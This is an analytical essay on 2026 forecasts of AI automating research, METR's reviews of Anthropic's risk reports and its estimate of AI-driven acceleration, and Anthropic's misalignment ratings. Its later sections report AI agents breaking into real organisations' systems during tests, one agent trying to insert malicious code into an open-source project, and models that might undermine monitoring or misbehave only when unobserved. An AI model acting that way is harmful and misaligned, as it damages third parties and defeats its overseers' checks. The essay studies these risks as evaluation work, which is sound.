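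Even so, forecasters' choices can matter more. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Ten doublings would take 2.4 years at the first rate, 3.6 at the second and 5.4 at the third. All three rates come from the same test results, which don't show on their own which period best predicts the future. A team that wants readers to understand its revisions could rerun the old model on the corrected measurements, then add the new systems, and change its judgements last. Nicholas Lewis broke down his climate estimate in a similar way. The order affects how much each step changes the forecast, but readers can see which steps depend on evidence.

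In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters said that a clearly superexponential trend in METR's data would shorten the forecast considerably. The forecaster added that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be much better evidence than time horizons, and that companies' revenue from AI coding might also help.

### Two more ways to estimate the date

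In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend was superexponential, which could lead to vastly different predictions. titotal had made a similar argument 14 months earlier.

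A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog had offered an answer to the first problem. A software engineer might spend a quarter of a 40-year career writing software, which is ten years of continuous work. An AI system that reliably completes ten-year tasks can therefore do more than any one person could in a lifetime, so the required horizon need not be infinite. This supports Lifland's original figure as an upper limit for a single worker, although many people usually work on a large program.

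AI models were also nearing the limit of what METR could measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters therefore could not use them to tell whether AI was close to completing month-long or year-long projects.

The group's favourite replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

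time to automation = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an AI company could do without human programmers once uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

This model's results depend on the starting measurement, today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey at Anthropic, employees' answers averaged 4. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only today's uplift.

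| Uplift in August 2026 | Source | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the METR study's range | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of the METR study's range | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's employee survey | autumn 2027 |

The dates differ by about two and a half years, so a better study of uplift could change the forecast substantially. Researchers can run such a study now, but nobody can yet observe how the time-horizon curve behaves at ten years.

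The doubling time is less certain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. Adjusting for one Anthropic model that was unusually strong for its date raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. He reasoned that employees probably exaggerate, but this distorts the trend only if they exaggerate more over time. That is true if they overstate the gain by a constant proportion. But if they overstate their total speed by a constant proportion, the true gain behind the early report of 25% may have been close to zero, and a trend measured from that report means very little.

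The simple formula leaves out several effects that the AI Futures Project's full model includes. In the full model, automation speeds up AI research, and the doubling time of uplift shrinks as AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks. The group then weighted the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods and adjusted the results by judgement. For the final forecasts, it assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

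| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were roughly half a year earlier than in April. They and Brendan Halstead agree much more about the early dates than the late ones. Halstead and Kokotajlo both see a 10% chance that AI will automate coding by January 2027, but the dates by which they see a 90% chance are almost 20 years apart. For someone deciding how soon to prepare, the disagreement between the medians may matter less than the agreement that automation could come within a year.

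Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that all three methods predicted similar dates. The agreement is only modestly encouraging, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and each method only sets how much progress is needed before the same underlying model applies. An error in that model would affect all three.

### The surprise of November 2026

Evidence to test the model arrived within three months, when METR estimated in early November that AI was already making Anthropic's research substantially faster. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. It found that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

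All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

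To get some of these dates, the authors kept the August model and discarded every simulated future without an acceleration of about 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth between the two dates, the forecast became later.

This filtering applies Bayes' rule by simulation, so it cannot add a future that the model left out. If fewer than one run in 25 matches the evidence, the matching runs may have the right acceleration for the wrong reasons, in which case they are a poor guide to what happens later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and found several possible causes, but could not reach strong conclusions. They published anyway because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

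Besides using the filtered model, the AI Futures Project extended recent trends in a few simple ways and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these trends come from Anthropic's own figures, so any errors in those figures affect the trends too. The observation that caused the revision is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public. If the pace were only 1.3 times the historical rate, the August model would have had little acceleration to explain.

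Other forecasters moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He saw many of the new forecasts as overdue, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also cautioned that observations of past progress are noisy, and that small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly change the forecast date.

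Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argued that METR's tasks are tidier than real research because a computer must be able to grade them. On OpenAI's real tasks, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam used almost no data from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed figures, whereas the November forecast depended heavily on Anthropic. Both analyses could be right about the companies they covered. Comparable task records from these companies would show whether they really differ or whether one kind of measurement is misleading.

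The forecast is easier to test than most in this field, because 2027 ends soon. Its condition could still make the outcome hard to judge. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by then and the companies have paused some of their work, the forecasters can attribute the delay to the pause and their critics can attribute it to the model. Recording now which pauses would count as a "substantial" slowdown, and how many months of delay to expect from each, would settle much of that argument.

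## Anthropic's claim about automated research and METR's review of it

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated that its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this claim and, in May, agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. One of its objections was that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR examined this speed-up in November, when it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

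### The February argument

Anthropic made the claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first it issued under a revised safety policy. The company worried that AI able to do nearly all research work could advance weapons, energy technology or AI itself fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If such a system also had dangerous goals, people might lose control of it. Anthropic considered outcomes on this scale at least plausible once AI could do this much research, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

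The argument therefore rested on the model's limits. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understands that field best. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet perform at the level of its own entry-level researchers. A model that cannot do an entry-level job is far from running a research programme, so Anthropic judged the risk very low. It believed the risk would stay very low even if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

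Anthropic did not write the argument as a calculation, but it has a simple structure:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model can automate research × chance of catastrophe if it can

Anthropic had to show that the first factor was close to zero because there was no agreed figure for the second. If the second were 10%, for example, the first would have to be below 1% to keep their product under one in 1,000.

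### How 16 employees became the main evidence

Anthropic listed five sources of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved about 21 of 45 |
| First internal suite: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal suite: scaled-down versions of research that Anthropic's staff had done | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 for ruling out entry-level ability |
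| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Relatively steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The first internal suite was saturated. The second had a limit, set by its designer's judgement, below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above that limit, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to show that the model couldn't do the job. The score doesn't prove that it could, because small, well-defined tasks leave out much of what researchers do. Software engineering is only one part of research, and Anthropic described its tracking of the pace of improvement as early-stage, which left the survey as the remaining evidence.

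Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with improvements to the software and tools around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They doubted it, saying that the model could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But they also estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

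### METR's objections to the survey

The survey's most important question was too coarse, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. If the chance that the model could automate research were 45%, the risk in the example above would be 4.5%, which is too high to call very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

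Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking a surprising answer is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could find only mistakes that overstated the risk.

Suppose half of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, and two people in each half misread the question and gave the wrong answer. The first count would be eight on each side, which is correct because the mistakes cancel. If Anthropic then questioned only the eight who said the model met the threshold, two would change their answers and the count would become six against ten. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason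 to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, yet it had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one had not answered.

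The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included the term ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's system of safeguards, and staff read in its first line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff may have overrated AI in the same way, which would mean Opus 4.6 was weaker than they thought. The survey's wording suggested an error in the opposite direction. METR couldn't tell which error was larger, and a survey of 16 people provided little evidence.

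### Faster research without full automation

METR's other two objections concerned the structure of the argument, so a better survey would not have answered them. Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but a model might be poor at AI research and still be dangerously good at something else. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in each field.

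METR also argued that AI does not have to automate research fully to be dangerous. It could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. This would not count as automating research in Anthropic's sense, but progress could become fast enough to create the same dangers. Anthropic had in effect omitted this route to harm from its model, and adding it would be a structural revision.

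Anthropic was aware of this route. In the same report, it recommended safeguards for any AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and judged that its own models could do neither. But its argument for the "very low" rating addressed only full automation. Its evidence about acceleration was mainly the employees' productivity estimates and the low-confidence tracking of past models.

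### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR graded each objection by its effect on Anthropic's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue added meaningful uncertainty to a claim or part of one but did not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue was likely to affect the main conclusion. The updated review contained four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones.

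| Claim in the February report | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

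METR could accept the third claim while doubting the second because it had other evidence. Its own evaluations, including time horizons, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 can automate research. If the survey result had a 60% probability with the capability and 95% without it, the survey lowers that chance only to 6.6%. Months of public use without a credible report of automation would be much more surprising if the model had the capability. If the probability of no such report was 5% with the capability and close to 100% without it, the chance falls from 6.6% to about 0.35%.

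But in February nobody had the evidence from public use, so it could support METR's conclusion in May but not Anthropic's earlier decision to release the model. METR wrote that with only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some of the issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

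METR also considered reassuring evidence from elsewhere when it graded the flaws, so "significant" is easy to misread as a judgement of how bad a flaw was on its own. If Anthropic ran the same survey on a stronger model, the same flaws could become critical.

### Nine weeks from first documents to publication

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unpublished supplement to the report. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, some results from monitoring for acceleration and an internal review of the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also used material from an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI, including answers to more than two dozen questions. The unpublished evidence made the risk look lower, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company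 to call it very low.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review, an original that assessed the February report as it stood and an update that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its sabotage review.

The update dropped two of METR's objections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer, whose omission it had graded a significant issue. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements employees were asked to imagine in the survey. This was a minor issue, but without the word, the survey seemed to have ruled out more than it had. Disagreements remained about the 50% option, the reliability of surveys, the use of AI research as an early warning and the possibility of acceleration.

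In nuclear reviews, assessors close a finding after checking the repair. METR, by contrast, dropped its two objections before Anthropic had published the corrections. As a safeguard, it recommended that people read the original version and promised another update if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinion.

Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication, but it removed nothing. METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

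METR published both versions on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the February argument nor the review applied to it. A reviewer that needs nine weeks can easily fall behind a company that releases a new model every few months.

### Lower confidence in August and September

In April, Anthropic stated that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its progress. In its August Risk Report, it judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in its February report to "low" in August, and also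 raised its rating for misalignment.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the August report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

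METR was right about that. If the true figure followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented spread), it would have a 46% chance of being above two. If the estimate was too high, as Anthropic claimed, and the centre was 1.8, the chance would still be 25%. The survey had a similar fault, because it recorded only whether each person's estimate was above or below 50%.

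METR later reviewed both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, Scripps News reports. When the August report came out, nobody had requested an outside review of it, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to do so, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's testing, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

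### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including measures of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. In May, METR had recommended tracking measures of this kind because they could show acceleration earlier than a survey. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

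METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

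This made it harder to check the result as METR had checked the claim about Opus 4.6. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months, so the lack of reports of automated research was some evidence that the model couldn't do it. Nobody outside Anthropic could learn much about the unreleased models this way.

METR's result also depended on how it did the analysis, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. Understated early progress would inflate the acceleration. For example, if the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration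 would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13 points a year, it would be only about 1.5.

Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged a doubling likely. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration when they began, so it is less likely that their expectations biased them toward this conclusion.

The November data also cast doubt on the view in Anthropic's February report that progress had been relatively steady. METR's faster trend begins in October 2025, four months before that report. However, Anthropic had few new models to measure by February and had described its confidence as low. Mowshowitz thinks that even in November, someone looking only at the released models could have seen one jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

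### Two different doublings

Anthropic's September finding and METR's November estimate measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. METR estimated how much faster benchmark scores were rising, whatever the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

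If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used the same figure for the acceleration due to AI in its November forecast. Both estimates, 1.8 and 1.7, are below Anthropic's threshold. AI alone would double the pace only if the total pace were about 2.25 to 2.4 times the old one, which is well within METR's range.

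In August Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 10% faster (again an invented figure), the 1.8 would become 1.98 relative to no AI.

Individual productivity is a further quantity, and it is usually much higher. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, standard economic assumptions give:

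researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much

Research also needs computing power, which AI does not increase in the same way. Kwa used a formula from researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of overall progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Raising output to 2.8 times the old level makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would require about 3.5 times the output. Kwa warned that AI may write longer code than people would, or code of little use. Correcting for length alone could lower the output estimate to about twice the old level. He settled on about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

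| What becomes faster | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's work, with Anthropic's best unreleased model | about 12 times | Informal staff polls, October |
| A researcher's total output, from coding help alone | about 2.5 times | Kwa, from code written in spring 2026 |
| Overall progress, due to AI | less than 2 times | Anthropic, August |
| Growth in benchmark scores, from all causes | 1.9 times | METR, since October 2025 |

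The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 was double what staff had given for a previous model a few months earlier. METR considered the figure very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true figure of 12 would make overall progress nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's range.

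Kwa also found a weakness in Anthropic's threshold, which counts only AI's effect on progress, not growth in computing power. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI raised researchers' output 3.5-fold, progress would be about five times as fast when the company reached its threshold. The total pace is the relevant measure for someone worried about how quickly dangerous abilities arrive, and it is closer to what METR measured.

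Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. In May, METR had raised the possibility that research could become much faster before AI fully automated it, and the November findings fit that description. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people, and that it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

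### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose the redactions and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

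In May, METR faulted Anthropic for reaching a conclusion that its published evidence could not support. Readers of the November report also lacked some of the evidence for its conclusions, but METR had seen that evidence and had no stake in Anthropic's products. The public benchmark trend gives some support for a doubling. The claims that AI caused most of the doubling and that nothing is about to slow it down depend much more on trusting METR. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

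Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a real reason for secrecy, but it also means that the evidence most relevant to the risk is the least likely to become public. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether the company had more reason to overstate the acceleration or to understate it.

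ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. To show that it is still below its threshold, Anthropic would have to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR could only guess at that figure after 11 weeks inside the company.

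## Anthropic's risk ratings after the incidents of 2026

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which are AI systems that pursue aims or use methods their developers would object to, from "very low" to "low". It had rated this risk "very low" since October 2025 and thought its arguments probably still supported that rating. Two weeks before the report, it had disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during tests.

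### Ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the danger that an AI system will use its access inside a powerful organisation to make later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company gave an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the scale it had in mind. It does not count honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people as part of this risk.

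Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might take on later. The second, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Claude Opus 4.6. The company's policy at the time required it to make a case about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy log that it judged Opus 4.6 to be below that level but found it increasingly hard to rule out that the level had been reached. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its February Risk Report also had a section on sabotage.

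| Report | Main model covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

A one-word rating can hide an increase in estimated risk. In April, Anthropic believed the risk had risen, but not enough to change the label, so it added a clause. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The August report covered more capable models, so a higher rating was fairly natural even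 without the incidents.

Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic added a changelog. One entry narrowed a passage about future risks from alignment risks in general to the kinds of failure already found in Mythos Preview. Another clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The rating stayed the same. The second correction slightly weakened the evidence, since a system can fail in parts that nobody attacked. The dated log at least let readers judge this, whereas the AI Futures Project had not given its critics such a log in 2025.

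Anthropic also changed the scope between the two ratings. In April it considered six routes to harm, leaving out any that depend on outside customers because Mythos Preview was not generally available. In August it considered eight, including interference with other AI developers and with major governments. A reader therefore cannot attribute the whole difference between the ratings to the incidents.

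### What happened in the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems and disclosed them on 30 July. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

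In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. In them it found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute in late July. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist on ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.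 Anthropic had not read the transcripts when it published its own report on 14 August.

The blog gives the institute's tests as the main reason for the higher rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents in general. The report covered models as they stood on 15 July, so in either case Anthropic was using later evidence to reassess models it already had. The earthquake team's discretionary clause for late studies served the same purpose.

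People can disagree about what the incidents reveal about the models' aims. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. The original explanation is partly convincing, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has not decided to harm a real organisation, so its behaviour is only weak evidence of hostile goals. But the explanation doesn't apply to the institute's tests, where the internet access was intentional.

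The incidents are better evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices a problem. The January break-in happened before the company published any of its 2026 reports on misalignment, but the company learned of it only in August. It attributed missing the break-in in July to its search method. In the April update, Anthropic had argued that it would have expected to see warning signs if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals. As in the negative-test example, the absence of warning signs is reassuring only if the company would probably have noticed them. The break-in shows that Anthropic can miss serious behaviour for months, although it was not a sign of the hidden, consistent goals that worried the company most.

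### How the August argument fits together

Anthropic divided the risk from misalignment into three kinds and treated each as a product of three factors:

risk = sum over the three kinds of (chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents)

Known misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models already have. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that testing ought to reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The claims listed in the August report supply most of the factors, in words:

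| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Will someone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

As for risks this table leaves out, Anthropic argued that its list of eight routes to harm was sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model was low.

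Mowshowitz pointed out that the decomposition is an accounting identity. It is true by definition, since every case of misalignment is either known or unknown and either pervasive or not. Nobody can measure most of its terms, but it is still useful because critics have to say which term is wrong. Mowshowitz accepted, with reservations, that pervasive misalignment was very unlikely in the current models, but he rejected the claim that someone would be somewhat likely to prevent the resulting harm. If such misalignment exists and is still unknown, Anthropic's tests have already failed to find it, which is a reason to expect Anthropic's other defences to fail too.

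That objection is about conditional probability, and it seems correct. The last factor has to be the chance of preventing harm from a model that has already passed every test. Using the chance of stopping an ordinary misbehaving model would make the factor too high. For the same reason, the record of all phishing attacks was the wrong source for estimates about attacks that had already beaten the defences.

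Mowshowitz also doubted the value of separating pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. A model that misbehaved only under a narrow condition, such as when it was confident nobody was testing it or when it had a great deal to gain, could be more dangerous than one that misbehaved everywhere. Anthropic had prepared its answers specifically for the eight routes, so its success with them is weak evidence that it could handle a route it had not thought of. Mowshowitz compared relying on that success to judging a system on the examples used to train it.

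### One claim behind several others

The first claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks people use to assess and control them. This claim does not correspond to any single factor in the formula, but it makes the other claims believable. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have been detected. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

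Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious harm occurs only if testing misses a dangerous tendency and nobody stops the model in time. Each condition has a probability of 0.1 if the claim about covert capabilities holds and 0.5 if it fails. The claim has a 10% chance of failing. The two conditions are independent within each case.

| | Claim holds | Claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.9 | 0.1 |
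| Testing misses the tendency | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nobody stops the model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both, in this case | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.009 | 0.025 |

The total is 0.034. An analyst who averaged each condition separately would get 0.14 for each, and multiplying these gives about 0.020. The correct answer is more than 70% higher. About 74% of it comes from the case where the claim fails, which has only a one-in-ten chance. With a third condition of the same kind, the correct answer would be almost five times the product of the averages.

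The example also shows that new evidence about whether the claim holds would help most. Halving the probability that the claim fails, from 0.10 to 0.05, reduces the total from 0.034 to 0.022. If Anthropic instead improved its controls so that they failed half as often when the claim holds, the total would fall only to about 0.030.

The April update had a similar dependence. Anthropic separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It described its sources of evidence as often independent, but it used its evaluations of covert capabilities as evidence for both estimates. Anyone who multiplied the two estimates would have had to allow for that overlap.

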